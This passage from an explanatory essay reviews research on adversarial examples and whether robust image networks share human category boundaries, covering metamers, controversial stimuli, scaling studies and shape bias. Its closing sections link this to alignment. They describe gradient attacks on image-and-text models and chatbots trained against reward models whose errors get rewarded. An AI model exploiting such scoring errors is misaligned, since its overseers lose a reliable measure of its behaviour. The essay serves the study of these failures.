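Each figure for the computed changes rests on only 12 to 40 answers, so the differences between the two kinds of change could easily be due to chance. The overall decline is too steep to be explained that way. But people mostly stopped seeing anything they could name, rather than seeing a different animal. The result is close to the finding that ordinary networks confidently label static as a cat. It mainly shows that the category accepts too many images, and is weaker evidence that its border with the neighbouring category is in the wrong place.

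Borji's attack also succeeded every time on an adversarially trained network that kept 45% accuracy under PGD. The attack succeeded on nearly every image for every network, so resistance to it hardly varied. This makes the correlation he computed across networks between robust accuracy and resistance uninformative. He found almost no correlation and concluded that the two are separate.

More importantly, the five people saw only images computed on the ordinary network. To make a robust network keep the label "horse", the search has to lower the loss for "horse", which on robust networks often adds things that look like parts of a horse. People might have recognised many of those pictures, so the experiment doesn't establish that robust networks make this kind of error as often as ordinary ones.

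### Gradients that people can read

The main early evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision came from their gradients. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss at each pixel as an image, to show which pixels had the most influence. The images looked like noise for standard networks, but for robust networks the influential pixels followed the edges of the object and other features that people would pick out.

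They also ran PGD with far larger perturbation budgets than in training. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original photograph on a standard network, but often looked like a member of the new category on a robust one. Gradually blending the robust network's image with the original gave fairly convincing intermediate pictures.

Tsipras and colleagues explain this by the choice of training attack. People ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them must have at least that much in common with people. They illustrate the resulting loss of ordinary accuracy with an artificial task that has one strong feature, which predicts the right label 95% of the time, and many weak features that a small change can reverse. Any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

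Adversarial training removes patterns that small changes can reverse. The patterns that remain need not be the ones people use, although the explanation is often taken to imply that they are. In the artificial task, the strong feature could be anything that an attacker cannot reverse, including the slant of a 7.

Tsipras and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and called their experiments "only exploratory". *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of robustness research, reports that networks made robust by other methods have similar gradients. It also warns that claims that these networks resemble human vision rested mostly on such pictures, and that a proper test would need human subjects. The later experiments in which changes computed on robust networks altered people's answers were such a test.

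More robustness doesn't always make the gradients more readable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured this by computation rather than by eye. It used a standard formula for visual similarity to compare each network's gradient with an independent estimate of the direction in which the image would become more typical of real photographs. The resemblance rose with robustness at first, but on small ImageNet pictures, networks trained to be excessively robust lost both accuracy and resemblance. This would be expected if training with too large a budget makes a network ignore changes that people notice, although the measure involved no people.

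A gradient describes how the network responds near one image, so even a perfectly readable gradient doesn't show where the label changes. For example, attacks on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence produced recognisable features, but tiny changes to images still flipped its labels.

### Different images, same internal response

Another test sets no limit on how much two images can differ. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made pairs of images that a network processes in almost the same way and asked whether people put both in the same category. The term "metamers" comes from colour research, where it refers to physically different lights that look identical to people.

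1. Show the network a photograph, say of a dog, and record the activity at one of its stages.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the noise image produces nearly the same activity at that stage.
4. Check that the network also gives both images the same label.
5. Show the new image to people and ask them to choose among 16 categories.

The procedure resembles the one Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild training images, except that it starts from noise instead of another photograph. In a network that passes information only forwards, images that match exactly at one stage also match at every later stage. So if people can't see a dog in the new image, the network has discarded a difference that matters to them.

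Feather and colleagues tested ten standard image networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. People recognised metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell at each later stage and ended near chance (about 6%). Many of the late-stage images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did two networks trained to recognise spoken words.

Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, cite the metamer study by Feather and colleagues as evidence for this. But late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images for every network the study tested, whatever its design or training. A network's vulnerability to adversarial attack was also a poor predictor of how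 recognisable its metamers were, so robustness itself may not explain the improvement.

The metamer study also found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did. Much of the mismatch with people is therefore specific to each network rather than shared by all of them. Similarly, when Borji made large changes of length 16, a separately trained network correctly labelled only 48.5% of the images that the original network still labelled correctly.

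### Steering neurons and predicting decisions

Robust networks can also help control activity in monkey brains. Reznik and colleagues report that Gaziv, Goulding and others found in 2025 that images computed on adversarially trained networks have predictable effects on neurons in monkey cortex. In 2026, Prince, Wang and others found that robust networks gave stronger control than ordinary ones. This fits the earlier finding that changes computed on robust networks steer people's answers, and it suggests that the similarity extends beyond those answers to activity inside the visual system.

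Qian and colleagues asked whether networks and monkeys find the same pictures easy and hard to classify. Two observers can both label 95% of pictures correctly and still disagree completely about which cars look most like planes. To compare them, the researchers used recordings from 100 neurons in each of two macaques that had looked at 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories.

1. Take two categories, say cars and planes, and find the direction in a monkey's neural activity that best separates them.
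2. Measure how far along that direction each picture falls. This number, the decision variable, shows how strongly the activity favours "car" over "plane".
3. Do the same with the activity in the last layer before a network's output.
4. Among pictures of a single category, correlate the monkey's numbers with the network's, and correct for noise in the measurements.
5. Average the result over all the categories and pairs.

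| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks much more similar to each other but no more similar to the monkeys. If robust networks were all converging on the way primates tell cars from planes, their correlation with the monkeys should also have risen.

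Researchers had mostly compared people and networks by error consistency, which measures how much two observers' mistakes fall on the same images. Qian and colleagues show that this score can't exceed (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), where d is the difference between the observers' accuracies. With accuracies 30 points apart, the highest possible score is 0.45 instead of 1, so a network much less accurate than people will look unlike them however it reaches its answers. The decision-variable method avoids this problem, but the study used only two monkeys, which viewed the images without having to classify them. The directions that separate the categories in their neural activity may not be the ones they would use to make a choice.

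The two lines of evidence from monkeys are compatible. A network that steers neurons has to predict which changes to an image will affect them, while matching the decision variables requires ranking many different photographs in the same order as the monkey's cortex does. A network could correctly predict the effects of small changes to each photograph and still rank the photographs differently from the cortex.

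### Images that make two networks disagree

A more direct way to look for misplaced boundaries is to find images that two networks label differently and ask people which label is right. Each person's answer must differ from at least one network's label. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the method in *Controversial stimuli* (2019) and used it on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. As Reznik and colleagues describe the results, people tended to agree with the robust network when its label differed from a standard network's. When two robust networks gave different labels, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image.

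An unrecognisable image shows that a network is overconfident, but it is a poor test of the boundary between lions and race cars, because people don't see it as either. Reznik and colleagues, including Golan, therefore restricted the search to pictures from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet photographs. They used four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

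1. Pick two of the networks, f and g, and two of eight categories, A and B. The aim is an image x that f labels A and g labels B.
2. Start the generator from random settings: 128 numbers that control the picture's appearance and two that control the mixture of A and B.
3. Try out 22 variations of these settings, and score each resulting picture by −ln f(A | x) − ln g(B | x). The score is low only if each network is confident of its own category.
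4. Move the settings towards the variations with the lowest scores, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.
5. Run eight such searches for each combination of networks and categories, and keep the three pictures on which the less confident of the two networks is most confident.

The search never uses gradients, so hidden gradients couldn't have protected a network from it. It produced 1,008 pictures across six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories. People saw each picture with the labels A and B, chose one, and marked their choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". They had no time limit and didn't know that the labels came from networks.

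| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 | Agreement with individual people on pictures aimed at this network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on clear cases. When all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched it 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority of the other people did so about 93% of the time. On a measure from −1 to 1 that also took account of confidence, the two convolutional networks scored slightly above zero, at 0.10 and 0.15.

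### Why the targeted networks scored 50%

The researchers chose pictures on which two networks disagreed and offered people only those two labels. Every answer therefore matched exactly one of the two networks, and the average across the four had to be 50%, however accurate they were. So these figures do not mean that robust networks are no better than chance at recognising lions.

The arithmetic did not determine how the agreement would be divided among the networks. If one network had matched people 86% of the time, its rivals would have matched them 14% of the time on the pictures they shared with it, and about 38% overall. Reznik and colleagues checked this with a simulation. For each of the four networks, they generated artificial answers from its preferences, adding enough randomness to make the simulated people disagree with one another as much as the real ones did. The network behind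 the answers agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, even on pictures aimed at it.

The simulation counters the objection that any network would do badly on this test. A single network with people's boundaries would have stood out, and none did. But the 50% average doesn't measure how far robust networks are from people in general, because four networks that all closely resembled people would still have averaged 50% on the few pictures on which they disagreed.

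The search succeeded easily, which is better evidence that the mismatch is substantial. Eight attempts per combination were enough to find 991 of the 1,008 pictures. On the most divisive third of the pictures, each network gave its own label an average probability of 99% when choosing between the two labels. Most people agreed with one another about these same pictures, so at least one robust network confidently placed each picture on the wrong side of a boundary that people found fairly clear. Nobody knows how often such pictures would turn up outside a search.

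Offering only two labels could also distort the result. Someone who saw a lion's face on a truck had to choose "lion" or "garbage truck", and could be certain that "lion" was the better label without being certain that the picture showed a lion. The experiments by Dujmović and colleagues on nonsense patterns show how strongly the options can shape people's answers. In this case, though, the restriction probably favoured the networks, because people naming the pictures freely would sometimes have given an answer that matched neither network.

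### Networks that nobody aimed at

When tested on pictures designed to target the other three, each of the four networks agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. The 17 robust networks in the earlier comparison agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%. Pairs of people agreed with each other 14 percentage points more often than that average (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). So targeting caused most of the drop to 50%, but even without it, networks agreed with people clearly less often than people agreed with each other.

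Some of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the pictures. The 17 networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. But robust networks were far more like one another than like monkeys on the pictures Qian and colleagues used, which nobody had selected for disagreement. The researchers evidently found pictures that split robust networks as a group, but they did not look for pictures that split people. A set chosen to do that would lower agreement between people too.

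Among the 17 networks, agreement with people had no statistically significant correlation with robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy or size, even though accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 39% to 61%. With so few networks, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.49 to be significant, even before correcting for several tests, so the data count against a strong relationship but can't exclude a moderate one.

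Reznik and colleagues tested no standard networks, so their experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training moved these networks' boundaries towards people's. The earlier study by Golan and colleagues provides better evidence on that point, and found that adversarial training did bring networks closer to people, at least for small images. The two results are consistent if adversarial training corrects some of the worst differences from people but leaves others that vary from network to network. That would support the conclusion of the argument from adversarial examples, that the network has not learned the human category, even for networks that resist small changes well.

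The training objective may be part of the reason. An ordinary classifier only has to tell the categories apart on the images it trains on. A generative classifier also learns what images of each category look like, and assigns a new image to the category most likely to produce it. This gives it some basis for classifying images very different from those it trained on. In the study by Golan and colleagues, generative and partly generative classifiers predicted people's answers better than ordinary ones on digits and CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues say this has yet to be tested on ImageNet.

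## Whether larger models and more training data make categories more stable

Many of the networks that researchers have compared with people on adversarial examples are small by current standards. Some image models now have billions of weights and have trained on more than 20 billion pictures. Larger models are generally better at recognising objects through blur, noise or a partial covering, but this does not necessarily protect them from adversarial examples. Accuracy under these conditions is an average over many pictures, whereas an attacker needs only one change that works.

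### Fewer errors on average, with errors still nearby

An ordinary change to an image is one made without a particular network in mind, such as fog, static or an unusual pose. Gaussian noise is one such change. Ford and colleagues give a formula that uses a network's error rate under this noise to calculate how far an attacker would have to move an image to cause an error, assuming the decision boundary is flat.

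With a standard deviation of 0.1 per number, the formula gives these distances to the nearest error:

| Share of noisy copies that the network mislabels | Distance to the nearest error (ℓ2) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Reducing a model's error rate in noise from one in 100 to one in 10,000 would move the decision boundary only 60% further away, although it would be a large improvement by ordinary standards. The boundary would still be within the perturbation limit of 0.5 usually used for CIFAR-10.

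No such formula exists for silhouettes or sketches. Recognising a silhouette means identifying an animal without its fur or colour, while resisting an attack means keeping the same answer when those cues are present but an attacker has slightly changed every pixel. A network could recognise silhouettes and still be vulnerable to attacks, or the reverse, just as the adversarially trained network in Fazlija's study was still easy to fool with a change of colour.

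### Texture and shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the best-known experiment on what networks rely on to recognise objects. They made images of objects with the surface of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's cracked grey skin or an aeroplane filled with clock faces. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, people named the shape almost every time, while four networks tended to name the texture.

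A year earlier, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) had tested networks on silhouettes filled with the surfaces of other objects. Shape influenced the labels somewhat for man-made things but little or not at all for animals. The networks couldn't classify glass figurines or outline drawings at all, though they got some plain silhouettes right. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* cites another group's figure of about 40% accuracy on silhouettes.

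Partial success on silhouettes suggests that networks use pieces of an outline, such as the curve of an ear, but not how the pieces fit together. Rearranging the pieces can test this. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) altered animal silhouettes to disrupt the overall arrangement while keeping the local features. They concluded that networks lack people's sensitivity to the arrangement.

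Relying on texture is different from relying on the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. People can see elephant skin but give it less weight than the outline of a cat. Training a network to give more weight to shape might therefore bring its categories closer to human ones but still leave it vulnerable to changes too faint for people to notice.

### Thirty-six models and six kinds of change

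Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures in five ways: random shifts in colour and brightness, translucent circles, translucent polygons, replaced backgrounds, and noise, blur or bad weather. A sixth test used paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. They call all six tests attacks, but they didn't use a model's gradients to compute any of them, so the results are mainly about ordinary changes.

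Their attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaged over the six kinds, it fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in weights. Those figures overlap, because larger models usually train on more pictures. A joint fit gave

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(weights).

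According to this fit, doubling the number of weights lowers the success rate by 3.8 points, while using a hundred times as many training images lowers it by less than one point.

The DINOv2 models support the result for model size. They learned without labels from the same 142 million selected images but differ greatly in their number of weights.

| DINOv2 model | Weights | Success of colour and brightness changes | Circles | Polygons | Replaced backgrounds |
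|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23 million | 4.9% | 60.2% | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Base | 87 million | 3.2% | 41.9% | 21.9% | 16.0% |
| Large | 306 million | 2.0% | 21.2% | 10.9% | 10.7% |
| Giant | 1,140 million | 1.9% | 13.4% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The joint fit probably understates the effect of more data, because several of the largest collections are also the least carefully selected. Two comparisons avoid this problem by keeping the model design the same. Attacks on a version of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, succeeded 27.1% of the time after it was trained on 400 million images and 24.3% after it was trained on 2.5 billion. For BEiTv2, another design, the rate fell from 25.4% to 20.1% when fine-tuning used 14 million labelled images instead of 1.2 million. The rates fell by 3.5 and 5.0 points, respectively, per tenfold increase in data. Neither model improved against the hardest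 polygon mask, which still succeeded about 70% of the time.

The choice of training images also matters. Zimmerli and colleagues tested a CLIP model trained on two billion images that an automatic filter had selected for quality. It handled changes of colour better than the model trained on 2.5 billion images, but heavy circles fooled it more often, 87.7% of the time compared with 77.3% for the other model. They suggest that the filter had removed photographs of partly hidden objects. PaliGemma, a model that takes both images and text, had more than twice as many weights as the largest DINOv2 model and had learned from 157 times as many images, but circles fooled it on 66.7% of pictures, five times as often as they fooled the DINOv2 model.

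A low average can also hide a serious weakness. Attacks on one large model, Swinv2-L, succeeded 16.8% of the time on average, but a single mask fooled it 47.2% of the time. That mask was the worst of only about two dozen ready-made changes, and an attacker who uses gradients can choose from vastly more. Within a model family, the same mask tended to be the most effective against every model, so someone who knew only the family could guess which mask to use.

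More data alone is unlikely to eliminate even these ordinary errors. If the trend for carefully assembled collections continued, the success rate would reach zero at about 263 trillion images, more than ten thousand times the largest collection in the study. This figure illustrates how slow the trend is, but the extrapolation is too long to be a forecast.

### Six people and the same masks

The six participants in this study saw the hardest polygon mask at three strengths. Five models chose among the same ten labels for photographs with the same masks.

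| | No mask | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained further on a similar mask | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2, base size | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| ViT-B, a transformer trained with labels | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |

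In Zimmerli and colleagues' figures, people were clearly ahead of the models only under the heavy mask. Three models did better than people under the light mask, and one did under the medium mask, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that people outperform every model at every mask strength. The exact gap is uncertain because each person saw 25 pictures at each strength, and people's 93.3% accuracy amounts to about ten mistakes in 150 answers.

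Three further rounds of training on masked pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the heavy mask from 26.2% to 87.2%, well above that of a CLIP model trained on two billion images. For a known kind of change, training on similar pictures can therefore help more than training on a much larger collection of ordinary ones.

### Animals filled with crosses

Recent experiments show that large models still have trouble with shape. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks in a study published in the journal iScience in 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a German news agency report, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways:

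- black silhouettes, which keep the outline and lose everything inside it;
- patches of texture such as fur, with no recognisable outline;
- many small copies of an object that fill the picture, which keep its details but destroy the large outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all these conditions. People always did better than the networks when only the silhouette was available. Models trained on pictures with text were more like people overall than ordinary image networks were, but they lost this advantage when the test isolated or disrupted the overall shape. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) reports He's view that current models are much less like people than many assume, even though they learn from photographs that people took.

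In a follow-up, the researchers filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People named them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "nematode". These are all standard ImageNet labels, so many of the networks were probably limited to ImageNet's fixed list, which has no label for "a cat shape made of crosses". An outline full of crosses does look a little like chain mail. The mistakes are still informative, because the list includes equivalents of "cat" and "butterfly", yet the networks' labels matched the pattern instead of the shape.

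Silhouettes also capture only part of an object's shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading, shadows and internal edges carry information about shape too, especially when an object is seen from an unusual viewpoint.

Very large training sets may help networks recognize objects from broken outlines. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented black-and-white pictures from 12 everyday categories. Sometimes only 35% of an outline remained, according to *Учёные объяснили, почему человек лучше ИИ распознаёт объекты по фрагментам*, a Russian news report from Ferra.ru on what appears to be the same experiment. Many networks did little better than chance. The only ones that came close to people had been trained on enormous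 image collections and then adapted to the task. People tended to join fragments that pointed in the same direction, and networks trained to do the same also did better.

Researchers disagree about whether scale can make categories fully stable. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that the texture bias of purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their design and that more data will not remove it. This is a position paper by an author at the company BrainChip, and its claim doesn't cover transformers. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) rejects the choice between shape and texture and proposes designs and training methods that combine local texture with the overall arrangement. The results on broken outlines count against the most pessimistic views of scale, but the adaptation to the task makes it hard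 to tell how much the extra data contributed.

### Whether models and people fail on the same pictures

A model could be as accurate as people on distorted pictures but misclassify different pictures than they do. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference using modelvshuman, an existing collection of human answers to distorted photographs in 16 categories. It covers 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, with four people tested on each.

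A given setting for blur and the same setting for contrast may be very unequal in difficulty, so they put all the distortions on one scale based on people's accuracy. For each person they converted the accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), and then computed

Δ = (average for the distorted pictures − average for the clear ones) / s,

where s is the standard deviation for the clear ones. Suppose the averages correspond to accuracies of 95% on clear pictures and 80% on blurred ones, which are 2.94 and 1.39 after the conversion. If s is 0.5, the blur scores −3.1. The scores fell into four groups, from almost undistorted to so distorted that people were guessing.

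Xu and colleagues then measured error consistency, as earlier studies had, and misclassification agreement, which is high when two observers give the same wrong answer on pictures that both get wrong. Under mild distortion, the pictures people got wrong were more consistent with other people's errors than with models' errors. Several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, so when a model and a person both got a picture wrong, they often made a similar mistake. The researchers conclude that, overall, no model approaches the agreement between people, and that models trained on images and text come closest most consistently.

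This method matches how difficult the pictures are for people, but it doesn't give models the same accuracy as people. By Qian's formula, error consistency can't exceed 0.62 if a model scores 20 points above or below a person. Part of the gap could therefore come from models being more accurate than people, as they usually were on the clearest pictures.

Image-and-text models usually learn from far more pictures, so their advantage also can't be credited to text alone. A model can also make human-like mistakes without being hard to fool. In tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, CLIP models generally did worse than their amount of training data would predict, even though they belong to the type whose errors are most like people's.

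### Image-and-text models under computed changes

CLIP labels a photograph by comparing it with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and choosing the best match. An attacker can use gradients to alter the photograph so that it matches a wrong caption more closely, much as in a targeted attack on an ordinary classifier. Salvatore's team used gradients to turn static into images that strongly match a caption, but because they didn't start from photographs, their results don't show how small a change would flip a real photograph's label.

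The tests by Zimmerli and colleagues don't provide the figure either. They leave gradient-based attacks to future work, and their results for CLIP, PaliGemma and SigLIP, another model that matches images with text, apply only to masks, colour shifts and the other ready-made changes. They tested PaliGemma by training a linear classifier on its internal features, not by asking it questions about the pictures, so an assistant built on the same model might behave differently. None of their 36 models is a commercial assistant that answers questions about pictures.

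Bartoldson and colleagues' small labelling study offers a little evidence about how such an assistant handles changes computed on another model. Their overall estimate implies that GPT-4 labelled about 44% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 64% for people. A white-box attack aimed at GPT-4 itself might have lowered its accuracy much further. But the study doesn't report GPT-4's answers on the unaltered pictures, which are tiny and often blurred, so some of GPT-4's errors may have had nothing to do with the attack. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

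Size seems to help when engineers combine it with adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger networks generally had higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, and Bartoldson's scaling law shows the same trend for CIFAR-10. They also cite work on language models in which larger models were not consistently more robust. An assistant that takes pictures and text combines vision and language components, so we can't assume that either finding applies to it.

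An adversarially trained image encoder, the part that converts a picture into numbers for the language model, could plausibly protect the whole assistant. If the encoder's output hardly changes under any perturbation within the budget, the language model receives nearly the same input whatever the user asks. Engineers could train the encoder this way without labels, because the second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use them. The protection wouldn't extend to perturbations larger than the budget. The assistant might also get worse at tasks such as reading small print or charts, because adversarial training discards some fine detail.

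To measure the benefit of a robust encoder, researchers would have to test the same assistant with an ordinary encoder and with a robust one, on unaltered pictures, pictures with random noise, and pictures attacked with full access to both the encoder and the language model. Outsiders can't run the last test on an assistant whose weights are secret. They can only attack it through queries or with pictures computed on other models, and the latter made Mądry's CIFAR-10 network look far more robust than it was.

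## What the evidence implies for AI systems that act on learned concepts

An image classifier usually labels pictures that someone else has taken, but many other AI systems use a learned concept to choose what to do. Chatbot developers, for example, often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. Training rewards both equally, so errors in the reward model can affect the chatbot's behavior even if nobody attacks the system.

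Zack Davis argues in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a function that judges nearly all ordinary actions correctly is not a safe guide for an enormous search through unusual ones. For him, this is a large part of why adversarial examples matter. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, an essay from the research institute FAR.AI, says safety researchers often assumed that systems would naturally become robust as they became more capable. If they don't, the essay argues, many proposals for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) will fail.

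### One error in a million and a billion candidates

Suppose a program scores bridge designs from 0 to 10. It scores every design correctly except one in a million, a bad design that it gives a 10. Only one design in 100 million deserves a 10. An engineer generates designs at random and builds the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

| Designs searched | Bad designs scoring 10, on average | Good designs scoring 10, on average | Chance that the engineer builds a bad design scoring 10 |
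|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.01 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

The scorer is 99.9999% accurate throughout. Someone who checked it on 10,000 random designs would have only a 1% chance of seeing a mistake.

Search is less harmful if large scoring errors are as rare as very good designs. Suppose each score is the design's real quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical design is real. The winner's real quality is about 2.3 standard deviations above average in a search of 1,000 designs, and about 4.3 above in a search of a billion. The winner's score is still too high, but more searching finds better bridges.

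Image classifiers look more like the first case, because their errors can be both large and confident. Gradient search also needs far fewer than a billion tries to find these errors. On the two-spheres task, an attacker could use it to find errors so rare that a billion random points would almost certainly miss them.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

In 2018, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether ordinary machine learning could remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains networks, to leave "weird squiggles" in what they learn, meaning inputs outside the training data that look typical of it but get the wrong answer. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, he did not think that by the time people tried to build artificial general intelligence with machine learning, anyone would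 have a competitive method without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He added that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to classify every altered version of a photograph correctly than to classify most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

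Christiano also questioned whether a safe system has to reproduce people's category boundaries exactly. He hoped to train systems to avoid irreversible harm by a wide margin, which they could do with many different boundaries. And if a system's own search produces strange inputs, engineers can train it on those inputs and repeat the process. Another participant objected that a system doing something as ambitious as preventing a nuclear war can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate, simpler task, because all of its reasoning affects whether it succeeds in avoiding one.

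Christiano claimed only that alignment methods had a better than one in three chance of continuing to work, without much continuing extra effort, as AI improved. He thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that they would not. The two were therefore closer on this broader question than their predictions about adversarial training suggest.

CIFAR-10 results since then support the direction of Christiano's prediction, since larger networks and more training images have both improved accuracy under attack. Bartoldson's team estimated that matching people would take far more computing power than anyone would use to classify small photographs. That much computing power is physically possible, so the estimate doesn't refute Christiano or prove Yudkowsky right.

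Yudkowsky's prediction about competitive methods has held so far. Companies have been openly trying to build general intelligence for years, and small changes to an image can still fool even the best published robust classifiers. Those classifiers also take more compute to train and are less accurate on unaltered photographs, so they are not clearly competitive with ordinary ones.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could both turn out to be right, because Christiano's prediction concerned altered versions of natural images, while Yudkowsky's covered any input a powerful search could find. A network that fulfilled Christiano's prediction might still classify static as a cat with high confidence.

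### Davis's hopeful reading and the replies

Davis thought the evidence available by 2024 slightly favoured Christiano. He relied mainly on the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in which image changes computed on robust networks also changed what people saw. Davis took this as a clue that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, could remove them. He called his eyes "inexpert" and said it might be too early to judge.

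The experiment is better evidence about the effects of changing a photograph than about what a wide search of possible images would find. Two years later, Reznik and colleagues easily found generated pictures that robust networks confidently classified differently from most people. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks assign many images to a category when people would not.

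A reply to Davis's essay points out that adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make, and correct labels for the results. For photographs, engineers can assume that a horse is still a horse if no pixel value changes by more than 8/255 of its range. There is no comparable rule for a concept such as "a good outcome for people". An advanced system searching for such outcomes also wouldn't be limited to small changes to familiar situations.

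Engineers could ask people to label the strange cases, but the same commenter notes that this would be slow and expensive. Human judgements of value may also have adversarial examples, as judgements about animals in photographs seem to. If so, the labels would be least reliable on the cases where the search most needed correcting. This is an extrapolation from vision, since no experiment described in the essay or the replies tests it for values.

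Another commenter doubted that the categories people care about in practice have smooth boundaries. For example, whether a business plan will be profitable might depend on tiny details. Davis's position was that some function from plans to profits exists, however complicated, and that the danger is a learned approximation that works on normal plans but fails on artificial ones. The objection still matters for robustness, because if a small change to a plan can really turn a profit into a loss, training a network to ignore small changes would teach it something false.

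### Images as a small version of the alignment problem

Stanislav Fort, who helped develop the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, argued in 2024 that researchers should treat image robustness as a small version of alignment. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so they teach a machine through examples. The machine then agrees with them on almost every ordinary picture, but an attacker can make it fail by slightly changing almost any picture. Fort expects attempts to teach machines human values to have the same problem.

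He sees two advantages in starting with images. The task is narrower, and researchers already have benchmarks that test models against an active attacker. A fixed set of test questions would miss this kind of failure. He argues that if nobody can make a machine reliably agree with people about what counts as a tortoise, that is a bad sign for harder concepts.

Fort's criticism of adversarial training is less convincing. He describes it as patching wrong answers one at a time, which he thinks won't scale to larger images and more categories. But networks trained this way also resist attacks on test photographs that weren't in their training data, so they learn more than a list of corrections. The alternative he proposed lost nearly all its robustness on CIFAR-10 when other researchers strengthened the attack.

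That failure does support his claim that the problem is hard. Fort quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini as saying that his field had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial machine learning in ten years and "got nowhere". In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented the field's history as a warning. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen, so "nowhere" is an exaggeration, though an understandable one because so many defences have been broken.

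### Go programs that lost again

One reply to Davis noted that Go programs have adversarial weaknesses even though they learn from the rules of the game rather than from human labels. This suggests that human labeling is not the only cause of such weaknesses.

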